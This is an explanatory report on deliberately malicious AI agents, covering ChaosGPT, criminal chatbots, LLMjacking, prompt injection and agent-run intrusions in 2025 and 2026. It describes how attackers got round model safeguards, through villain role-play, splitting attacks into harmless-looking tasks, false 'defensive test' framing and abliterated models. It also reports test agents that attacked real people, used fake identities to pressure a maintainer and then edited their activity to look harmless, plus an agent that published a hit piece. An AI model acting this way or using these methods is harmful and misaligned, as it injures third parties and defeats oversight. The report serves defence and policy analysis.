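# AI agents built to do harm: who builds them, how the threat grows, and what can stop them

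## What is a deliberately malicious agent project?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, planning and acting towards a goal with little human input. A malicious agent project is one whose builder or operator intends the agent to cause harm. In an early case in 2023, the maker of ChaosGPT told it to "destroy humanity", but it destroyed nothing. By 2025 and 2026, people with more practical aims were using agents to help carry out break-ins at real organisations.

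Most agents do legitimate work such as programming, research and customer service. Malicious agents are built the same way, which is much of the reason these projects are hard to define, count or stop.

### The parts of an agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines an agent as an AI system that makes plans, works through many steps with uncertain outcomes, and changes its environment, for instance by writing files or acting on websites, with little or no human supervision.

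An agent has four parts. The model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. On its own, it cannot open a file or send an email. The scaffold is the code around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it chain steps. The tools might be a web browser, a command line or an email account. The goal is usually a few sentences of plain language.

In each round of the loop, the scaffold sends the model the goal, a description of the tools and a record of everything so far. The model replies with a next step, such as running a command or opening a page. The scaffold carries out that step and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the task is finished or something breaks. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of Manus, a popular agent that searches the web, develops software and buys things online.

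Nothing in this setup is specific to crime. An agent that looks for holes in a company's network to report them can use the same model, scaffold and tools as one that looks for them to steal from the company. The two agents differ in a sentence or two of the goal and in who wrote it.

### Three ways to get a model

Scaffolds are easy to get. OpenClaw, for example, is free and runs on people's own machines. According to Casper and colleagues, it and its offshoots became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history. Training a leading model from scratch, however, costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so nearly everyone uses a model that someone else trained.

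People who build agents usually get the model from a provider, a company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it. The scaffold sends each request over the internet, and the provider's computers return the reply. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer et al., 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. Using a provider has a drawback for malicious builders, because the provider handles every request and can look for signs of abuse. Providers also have safeguards, namely refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and replies, and account checks. A law could also require know-your-customer checks, in which a provider verifies who a customer is before serving them.

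An open-weight model avoids all of this. Its developer publishes the parameters, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and alter it. One common alteration produces an abliterated model, which no longer refuses requests. The operator can run such a model without a provider, and the developer cannot recall it. The operator does give up some ability, since Casper and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the skill. The operator also needs hardware, which is why some people propose compute monitoring, or tracking who uses large amounts of AI hardware and for what.

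Attackers can also steal through LLMjacking, which means using someone else's model access or AI server without permission. The victim may be a customer whose account key leaked, or a firm that left its own server open to the internet. Cohen and Fogel (2026) report in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* that honeypots run by their firm, Pillar Security, recorded 35,000 attack sessions from December 2025 to January 2026. Honeypots are decoy systems that attract and record attackers. Behind the attacks, Cohen and Fogel found a supply chain for finding exposed servers, checking that each one worked, and reselling access commercially. The provider's safeguards still apply to a thief using a stolen account, though the activity appears under the account holder's name, while a badly run private server may have no safeguards.

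The choice of route also affects how much outsiders can see. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. They concluded that agents leave fewer visible traces as they move from cloud services to machines their operators own.

### Intent as the test, and four kinds of project

Intent is an awkward basis for a definition because nobody can inspect it directly, but the alternatives are worse. A definition based on damage would leave out ChaosGPT. It would also include a coding agent that, according to Bollinger and colleagues, received a routine bug-fix task at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025, deleted and rebuilt the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. A definition based on design would include either everything or nothing, for the reasons above.

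An agent project is deliberately malicious if either its builder or its operator, who may be different people, intends harm. Someone who builds an agent for fraudsters has a malicious project even before it has any customers. Someone who uses an honest company's coding agent to commit fraud also has a malicious project, although the company does not.

The most visible malicious agent projects are stunts and provocations. The maker publicly gives an agent a monstrous goal to amuse people, alarm them, or make a point. It is often doubtful that the maker wants the agent to succeed, but the agent has still been told to pursue the goal, and a more capable model would do so more effectively.

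Other people build tools to sell to criminals. They make their money from customers, and the harm happens later and elsewhere. Reselling stolen model access is part of this trade, since it lets the buyer use a working model without opening an account.

Criminals and states that run operations themselves use agents to get money or intelligence, as in the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a group it thought was most likely Chinese and state-sponsored. These operators have strong reasons to keep their work secret, so the public learns of it mainly from whoever detects it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that agents substantially lower the barriers to cyberattacks and bring them within reach of people with less technical skill. This effect is called uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with AI than without it.

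Researchers' demonstrations only partly fit the definition. The researcher intends the agent to carry out an attack, but on a target the researcher controls and without harming anyone. Demonstrations belong on the list because anyone can copy and use published attack code, and because later accounts can easily present a demonstration as a crime. Gardhouse and colleagues, for instance, describe attackers who hid instructions in a website to make Google's Antigravity agent steal a user's credentials and code. Their source is a write-up by the security firm PromptArmor, and the case appears to be a demonstration with no known victim.

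### Harm that no operator asked for

In late July 2026, agents in a British government test attacked people who had nothing to do with it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates the most advanced models, had set the agents a security challenge inside a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. To measure the most the models could do, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

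According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 therefore took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, though most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity.

In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. After a public challenge, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also tried to send harmful files to strangers and to plant instructions where other AI coding tools might pick them up, and one agent left behind accounts that later agents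 found and used. AISI noticed on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network. It stopped the runs within an hour and has found no resulting harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases on 4 August, the same day as AISI.

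AISI intended none of this, so the episode was not a malicious agent project. It is an example of misalignment, in which an agent pursues its task by means its operator did not want. Part of the cause was errors in some prompts, which made the challenge look impossible to solve legitimately. OpenAI also pointed out in its account that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. The errors are only a partial explanation, because some agents strayed even when they had all the instructions they needed. AISI cannot yet say to what extent the agents' reasoning treated the targets as real or as part of a fictional exercise.

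People who study these systems disagree about how much the machine's own role matters. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Mitchell thinks that talk of rogue AI hides the human decisions involved, and that people who deliberately equip capable agents to cause harm are a more immediate danger. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, answered that developers have multibillion-dollar incentives to prevent such conduct and still cannot. The two views are compatible. The incident does show that behaviour is a poor guide to intent, because fake accounts pushing malicious code would have looked to the maintainer just like a criminal operation.

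### Hijacked agents

An outsider can also take control of an honest operator's agent. Agents read web pages, emails and documents as they work, and all of it reaches the model as text, much as its instructions do. An outsider can hijack the agent by hiding commands in that text, a technique called prompt injection. Gardhouse and colleagues treat hijacking as one of the two general categories of misuse, alongside running one's own malicious agent. The Antigravity demonstration was a hijack. In such cases the outsider intends the harm, but anyone who traces the agent will find an innocent user.

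Abuse of somebody else's agent is harder to distinguish from a malicious project when an outsider takes full control. Tricking a shopping agent into leaking one password is still abuse of somebody else's agent. But an outsider who seizes the server, replaces the goal and keeps the agent running for weeks has become its operator, and it makes more sense to count that as a malicious project on stolen access. A workable rule is to ask who set the goal the agent was pursuing when the harm occurred.

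### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

Applying that rule requires evidence about the goal, and often only the operator has any. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an account named crabby-rathbun. The contributor was evidently an OpenClaw agent. The project requires a human behind new code, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recounted that the agent responded with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. The post was about 1,100 words long, accused him of "gatekeeping" and mixed research about him with invented facts.

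Nobody claimed the agent at first. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that either a person had told the agent to retaliate, or the attack had emerged, without any such order, from the agent's "soul" document, a text file that defines an OpenClaw agent's personality and that the agent can rewrite. From activity records, Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours in. This suggests that nobody was typing by hand, but it is little help in working out what instructions the agent had when the 59 hours began.

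The operator then came forward anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. The operator's usual guidance was along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so that no one company saw everything the agent did, and had left it running for six days after the post. The agent's soul document called it a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down and not to be an asshole. It contained no order to harm anyone and no trick for getting past safeguards. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines got into the file.

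Shambaugh, the victim, estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, which would be closer to negligence than to a malicious agent project as defined here. The other estimates are a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, which would make it a malicious agent project, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. These doubts are reasonable, because the operator is unverifiable, may have made up the soul document, and could have messaged the agent at any point. People do pose as agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes a large amount of clearly human activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents. The security writer Bruce Schneier covered the case under the heading *Malicious AI* (2026), and a reader commented that nobody can know the agent was autonomous without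 seeing the prompt. The reader has a point, and the same lack of evidence also makes it hard to call the case malicious.

Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the operator ordered the attack or neglected a badly configured agent, since targeted harassment is now easy and hard to trace either way. That is true for the target, but the distinction matters to anyone who wants to count malicious projects or decide what an operator deserves. Shambaugh's remedy includes agent identification, which uses credentials or signatures to show which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. Such a scheme could have identified the operator in February, but it could not have shown what the operator intended.

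### Security-testing agents

Sometimes even the full text of an agent's goal would not show whether the project is malicious. In penetration testing, authorised experts or AI systems simulate attacks on a network so that its owner can fix the weaknesses before real attackers exploit them. An agent built for this work has to look for ways in and try them, just as an attacker's agent does, and its instructions may read the same. The difference is that the owner has given permission, but the contract granting it sits outside the software, and the model has no reliable way to check it.

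If a firm publishes a testing agent for defenders and a criminal downloads it, only the criminal has a malicious project. A seller who advertises "testing" software to thieves is harder to classify. The judgment then depends on who the customers are, what the seller promises them, and whether the product includes functions an honest tester wouldn't need, such as collecting ransoms.

Providers face the same ambiguity each time they set their safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that new models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. The software's maintainers need to fix each of these flaws before someone else finds it and uses it to break in. If a provider blocks every request that resembles an attack, it also blocks the people who fix the flaws. If it lifts the block for testers it trusts, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for AISI, it has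 to establish who those testers are and which systems their agents can reach.

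## What became of ChaosGPT and the first criminal chatbots?

ChaosGPT first appeared in a YouTube video on 5 April 2023. Its anonymous maker had taken Auto-GPT, a free scaffold that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards had released six days earlier, and assigned it the role of a villain. An Auto-GPT user enters a name, a role and up to five goals, and a model then breaks the goals into smaller tasks and works through them. Other early users tried it on tasks such as market research and business plans.

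The agent's role this time was a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". IFLScience published its five goals: wipe out humanity, take over the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and become immortal. Each goal came with a line of explanation, such as the third's, that the AI "finds pleasure in creating chaos and destruction".

The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the agent ran on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official paid service. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had come out in March. The agent's scaffold, Auto-GPT, let it browse the web, read and save files, run code and talk to other GPT agents. Auto-GPT can wait for its user to approve each step, but the maker switched on "continuous mode", which removes that check. The Quint quotes the accompanying warning that the program might "run forever or carry out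 actions you would not usually authorize".

### What the agent did

At each step in the roughly 25-minute video, the program printed the model's "thoughts", its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan. Futurism reported that the first plan was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and then work out how to use the weapons. The search turned up the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961.

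ChaosGPT then enlisted a second agent to research weapons. In Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, the second agent replies that it is focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tells it to ignore its programming, but it still refuses, and ChaosGPT goes back to searching Google. Both agents ran on GPT-3.5, so they had the same safety training. The training failed in ChaosGPT, probably because its instructions cast it as a villain from the start. In 2023, a few sentences of role-play were enough to get a commercial model to plan mass murder, though it planned badly.

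The only effects outside the maker's computer were on Twitter. One tweet called humans "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence", and another asked what would happen if the agent got hold of a Tsar Bomba. The account had 19 followers when Vice covered the story two days after the video came out. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, counted 119,000 views of the video in its first week and more than 400 likes for the more popular tweet.

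In a second video, ChaosGPT ranked its goals by how achievable they were. According to its printed reasoning, it settled on manipulation because it lacked the resources to destroy humanity. Harrison Dupré, in *AI Tasked With Destroying Humanity Now Trying New Tactic*, reported that the agent planned to read the replies to its tweets, research manipulation techniques, and win people over using only legal means, to avoid legal complications. Its Twitter account had about 10,000 followers by then, and the comments were more mocking than admiring. Press coverage probably drove most of the growth in followers.

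Nobody seems to have recorded how ChaosGPT ended, but its maker most likely got bored. A user in *ChaosGPT*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, wondered whether it was running at all, because a copy of Auto-GPT on somebody's laptop stops when the laptop is turned off. Continuous mode kept the agent going only as long as its maker left it on and paid for the model.

### How people read it

Many people found ChaosGPT funny. Someone posted the video on Auto-GPT's chat server with the comment "This is not funny", but Vice's writer disagreed because the campaign so far consisted of two tweets. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also acknowledges that the maker may have intended a joke. A forum user thought the agent was closer to a troll bot than a hacker, since it was no better than a typical hacker at breaking into anything.

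That was a fair description of April 2023 but a poor basis for predictions, because ChaosGPT's failure had little to do with its goals. Auto-GPT also got stuck in loops, lost track of the task and left things half finished when people gave it ordinary work. ChaosGPT was harmless because agents in general worked poorly, and developers had strong commercial reasons to improve them.

Others focused on the fact that someone had given the order at all. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* called the episode an example of the "unilateralist's curse", which means that when many people can each do something alone, only one of them has to act for it to happen. The newsletter argued that if someone builds AI that can cause severe harm, one person asking for that harm will be enough. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) called ChaosGPT "merely a warning", because it could not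 form long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) still described such demonstrations as "impotent", though it said they hinted at what a more sophisticated agent might try.

Later events fit this reading best. Somebody gave the order within a week of the software's release, so at least one person was willing, though this doesn't show how many such people there are or whether there will always be some. Agents have also gained some of the missing abilities, and have helped to hack real organisations since 2025.

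A third view, which circulated in online discussions of AI safety, was that an agent's goal hardly matters. On this view, ChaosGPT was no more dangerous than the same software asked to make cookies, because a capable enough agent could do terrible damage as a by-product of pursuing almost any goal. The standard illustration is an AI that is asked to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into them. By one account, "make paperclips" was also the most common trial task people gave Auto-GPT.

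Sceptics replied that a model would have to misunderstand its instructions badly to behave like that. One of them gave GPT-3 the same story four times and asked whether the AI assistant in it had satisfied a man's request. The man asks the assistant to end cancer, and it kills all life on Earth so that nobody can get cancer again. All four answers condemned the killing, though the tester counted two of them as accepting that the assistant had technically done what the man asked. The test shows that the model could tell a good outcome from a literal one when asked directly, but an agent in the middle of a long task may never check for the difference.

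Events in 2026 support part of the third view. The agents in AISI's tests attacked outsiders without being asked to. *The Transcripts of OpenAI Models Plotting Together to Commit an Actual Crime* (Tangermann, 2026) covers OpenAI's investigation of how its own models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But "no more dangerous" goes too far. AISI's agents strayed in only a small share of runs, and they were already working on a hacking exercise, not a harmless task like making cookies. An agent whose operator wants it to attack strangers will try every time, unless the model refuses.

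### Manifestos on Moltbook

Few people have publicly followed ChaosGPT's example. The nearest thing to a successor appeared in early 2026 on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, where an agent named "evil" posted "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE". The Standard quoted its line "the age of humans is a nightmare that we will end now", and nextpit reported that it set out a four-step plan for "total human extinction". Most replies from other agents were dismissive or incoherent, and one agent wrote that the post was "giving edgy teenager energy". The manifesto caused a good deal of alarm among humans, but no known action followed it.

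It is unclear whether an AI wrote it. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, noted that some people seemed to be posing as agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have, and that a security hole let people post as any of them.

Li looked for human influence in the timing of posts. Moltbook's agents mostly ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a fixed schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at regular intervals, while manual prompting makes the intervals irregular. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. A result below 0.5 suggested that the agent was running by itself, and one above 1 suggested that a person was prompting it. The account behind the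 first anti-human manifesto scored 0.88, which is inconclusive.

Li got better evidence when a security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, after which people had to reconnect their agents. Anti-human material then fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%, the steepest drop of any of the site's viral themes. Li takes this to mean that people had been driving the anti-human posts.

That is plausible, but a passing craze would produce the same pattern. The two versions of *The Moltbook Illusion* also describe the restart differently. The earlier version reports that human-prompted accounts dominated the first six hours. The later one covers the first few days and reports that self-running agents resumed before their human operators re-engaged. In both versions, no viral theme started with a clearly autonomous agent.

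Hostility was rare on the site. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied more than 27,000 Moltbook agents over nine days and found 21 pro-human statements for every anti-human one. They also found that adversarial posts drew six times the engagement of normal ones, which gives anyone who wants attention a reason to write them.

A model with a theatrical personality could write a "TOTAL PURGE" manifesto without having destruction as a goal, and then spend the rest of the week discussing cryptocurrency. ChaosGPT, by contrast, had written goals and took steps towards them, though poor ones. Other agents with openly destructive orders are hard to find in the public record from 2024 onwards. A joke like ChaosGPT loses its effect when repeated, and anyone who seriously intends harm has good reason to keep quiet.

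### WormGPT and FraudGPT

Within months of ChaosGPT, sellers were offering criminals AI for more ordinary purposes. Most of these products were chatbots that wrote scam emails or code. The customer had to do everything else, so few were agents in the strict sense.

WormGPT was the first criminal chatbot to become famous. In July 2023, Daniel Kelley reported for the email security firm SlashNext that its seller had built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021, and claimed to have trained it further on material about malware. Kelley asked it for an email pressing an account manager to pay a fake invoice and found the result alarmingly persuasive. Subscriptions cost roughly €60 a month or €550 a year.

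WormGPT lasted only a few weeks after that. Its main selling point had been its lack of safeguards, but by the time the journalist Brian Krebs interviewed its developer in August 2023, it had started to block requests about subjects such as murder, kidnapping and ransomware. The operators closed it that month and blamed the publicity.

FraudGPT appeared on Telegram later in July 2023. Rakesh Krishnan of the security firm Netenrich found it on sale for $200 a month or $1,700 a year, and the seller claimed more than 3,000 sales and reviews. Nobody established which model it used. The security firm Trend Micro surveyed the market that August and found no solid evidence that FraudGPT and several similar products worked at all. Criminals who buy a fake product can't complain to the police, so selling one to them is fairly safe.

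### What buyers were paying for

The products that did work usually ran on other people's models. In *Malla* (2024), Zilong Lin and colleagues at Indiana University examined 212 malicious services and projects built on language models. They identified eight underlying models and recovered 182 jailbreak prompts, which are instructions that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Some sellers used open-weight models that had few restrictions. Others added a jailbreak prompt to a commercial model and charged for access.

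The WormGPT name remained in use after the original product ended. In 2025 the security firm Cato Networks gained access to two chatbots sold under that name and got them to reveal their hidden instructions. One was a wrapper around Grok, the commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Google's threat intelligence team reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, which also appeared in 2025, relied on several outside AI products, including Google's own Gemini, although its seller advertised a custom-built, self-hosted system.

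Prices fell as the trade went on. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, reported in November 2025 that a product called WormGPT 4 cost $50 a month, or $220 for lifetime access. A rival, KawaiiGPT, was free. Low prices are to be expected when the seller contributes only a jailbreak and a chat window. The customer is mainly spared finding a jailbreak that still works and opening an account with a provider.

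A provider can take all of a wrapper's customers offline at once by cutting off the seller's access to the underlying model. No provider can shut down an altered open-weight model this way.

### What criminals said about them

Criminals were often unimpressed. The security firm Sophos read four underground forums for *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (2023). On two of them, it found only about 100 posts on AI, compared with about 1,000 on cryptocurrency over the same period. Many users suspected that WormGPT and its imitators were scams, and others doubted that a chatbot could write useful malware. When Sophos looked again in early 2025, most of the scepticism remained, though a few sellers had added AI features to tools for sending bulk email and researching targets.

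Trend Micro's 2024 follow-up found the same caution among criminal suppliers, who had largely given up training their own models and were instead selling jailbreaks for existing ones.

These surveys are good evidence that the first criminal chatbots were overhyped, but weaker evidence about how much criminals use AI. Someone with an ordinary chatbot account and a working jailbreak doesn't need to shop for WormGPT or discuss it with strangers, and the most capable groups are the least likely to explain their methods on a forum. The forum users were also mostly judging software that produced text for them to copy and paste, so their opinions are little help in judging agents that can carry out the next step themselves.

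## What have malicious agents done since 2025?

Since mid-2025, malicious agents have stolen data from companies, universities and governments, rebuilt malware for what looks like a Russian intelligence operation, and held at least one victim's databases to ransom. Unlike the first criminal chatbots, which wrote text for their customers to use, these agents ran commands themselves. In every well-documented case, a person still set up the operation and chose its goal.

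Most accounts of these attacks come from security firms, which sell protection against them, and AI companies, which want to show that they catch abuse. These companies also hold the logs, so outsiders can rarely check the details. An account is more convincing when a government, the police or another company has confirmed part of it.

### GTG-1002 and its critics

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It had detected the campaign in mid-September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

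The operators used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside a scaffold that connected it to ordinary open-source hacking tools. They told Claude it was working for a security firm on a defensive test, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to breaking in, and decided what to take. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work and that people made four to six important decisions in each campaign.

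Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Security researchers criticised the report within days. It contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as server addresses that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Anthropic also had to correct its claim that the agent made thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked, in Ars Technica, why models would give attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else got refusals and nonsense. Another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic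 of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence.

The complaint about missing traces was fair. The 80 to 90% figure is the weakest number in the report because it depends on how one counts steps, since choosing whom to attack is a single step and scanning a network can be thousands. LeCun questions Anthropic's motives, which does little to show that the campaign didn't happen.

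Anthropic's next big collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), did include indicators of compromise. It also reports that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Free software such as PentAGI now gives anyone who downloads it much of the same scaffold that GTG-1002 used.

### JADEPUFFER, the ransomware agent

In late June 2026 an agent broke into a company's systems, encrypted and destroyed data, and left a ransom note. The security firm Sysdig, which named the attacker JADEPUFFER, called it the first documented case of ransomware run by an agent. The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and moved on to a server that held the victim's databases. It also stole credentials and set up ways to get back in. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*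 reports that the agent ran more than 600 distinct pieces of attack code. Sysdig found evidence that several models were involved. It did not name the victim.

People disagree about how much the agent did alone in this case. Michael Clark, who leads threat research at Sysdig, told CyberScoop that the model's decisions drove the attack "end-to-end". But he also said that a human chose the victim, pointed the agent at it, and set up the servers that controlled the attack and received the stolen data. The agent logged in to the database with administrator credentials that it had not found on the victim's systems, so a person had probably obtained them in an earlier break-in. "End-to-end" is accurate only if this preparation doesn't count as part of the attack.

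Sysdig's evidence that the agent acted autonomously during the attack is reasonably good. The code explained its aims in plain language, as code written by models tends to, which shows that a model wrote it but not that a model decided to run it. The timing is more persuasive, because when one step failed, the agent read the error, switched methods and tried again 31 seconds later. An ordinary script can retry that fast, but it can't normally work out a new approach from an error message, and a person copying code between windows would struggle to work that quickly.

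Clark's broader conclusion, that anyone who can pay to run an agent can now carry out a full ransomware operation, goes too far. In this case a person supplied a working administrator password, the attack servers and a suitable victim, which are a large part of what ransomware crews have always had to find or buy. Sysdig had also seen only one victim.

Security firms compete to announce firsts in attacks by AI agents. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* describes two campaigns against governments and financial firms in Latin America in which agents carried out the attacks from initial access to data theft. The company says these were among the first such campaigns it had observed.

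### The July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government

Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs acknowledged in August that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July. The Financial Times had already reported the attack. According to Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, the agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days.

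Tenable, which sells software for finding security weaknesses, calls the attack "near-autonomous". The ministry's statement is good evidence that the attack happened and involved agents. It is weaker evidence of how little the humans did, because a victim can see commands arriving on its network but not who or what decided to send them.

### Russian espionage that repairs its own tools

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. In the cyber cases, Anthropic found no malicious use of its stronger Fable and Mythos models.

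The most capable group in the report is GTG-20006. Public reporting links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic considers its own attribution consistent with that reporting. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and was particularly interested in military drones.

Spies have always had to rebuild their malware once security products could detect it, and that work is much of the reason detection is worthwhile. GTG-20006 automated the rebuilding. Its agents tested the group's malware against security products and changed it until none flagged it. Other automated workflows registered web addresses, sent phishing emails and watched for victims who fell for them. The human operators directed the break-ins and rewrote the instruction files when a workflow needed adjusting.

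The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also took the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days reverse-engineering it. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi so it could send guests to pages that tried to infect their devices.

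Microsoft had described the hotel method in its own July 2026 report, so this is one of the few Anthropic cases with partial outside confirmation. Anthropic hedges its conclusion about the self-repairing malware, saying that capable attackers can "at least in theory" evade new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

### ShinyHunters and the trade in stolen access

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals data in bulk and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude, each with its own tools. Their operators often gave an agent a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password gave access to, and let it work out how. Many of the operators did not understand the systems they were stealing from.

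One French-speaking affiliate used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. Another broke into a software company and used its access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers. That affiliate then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In a different break-in, an attacker used one stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

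The affiliates stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed that they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, though only their own statement supports this. One attacker claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies it was extorting.

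When the affiliates found a victim's keys to an AI service, they used them to run AI models on the victim's account, which is known as LLMjacking. They used one stolen key for about three weeks of attacks on other organisations. A lone French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations entirely on stolen keys and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had earlier robbed hotel booking platforms, attacked roughly 30 AI companies in four days to try to get into an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

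These cases are good evidence that small groups with some skill can now do much more. None of them shows a complete beginner doing the same, and nobody knows how much these attackers would have managed without AI. Anthropic sums up the cases by saying that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, but its own evidence is mixed. GTG-20006 looks like an experienced intelligence operation, and ShinyHunters was already notorious. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations, used agents to search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible finds in a month. This group fits Anthropic's claim better because two of its members were undergraduates, but both were studying in a school of computer and communication engineering, and one had interned at a security company.

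### The agent in Symantec's honeypot

In the summer of 2026, an agent looking for an AI model to hijack connected to a honeypot that the security firm Symantec had disguised as an unprotected AI server. The agent sent it a complete set of instructions. An agent that hijacks a model has to send its instructions to the model's server, so whoever runs the server can read the plan.

*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the instructions gave the agent about 74 tools and allowed it up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The agent's task was to scan the internet for targets, break in, steal databases and passwords, install software that mines cryptocurrency, and reinfect machines that their owners had cleaned. To get past any safeguards in the hijacked model, the instructions described stealing credentials as ordinary development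 work.

Symantec did not identify the operators. Its researchers found no new techniques in the instructions, but thought that combining so many known ones in one agent would let less skilled people run broad campaigns.

The honeypot never ran the attacker's tools, so Symantec recorded the agent's design but did not see it carry out an attack. The operators were willing to let the agent take up to 100,000 actions, but that limit is not evidence that it could do anything useful for that long. No victim is known. The agent is still the clearest example of one meant to choose its own targets, and it depended on strangers leaving their AI servers open.

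### BOSSAI: one operator, twelve agents

The most detailed record of a malicious agent project comes from the attacker's own server. Researchers at Acronis, a backup and security software company, at first thought the server was a badly configured development machine. It held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's command history, hacking tools and victims' data. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a network of 12 agents and attributes it to one person in Taiwan.

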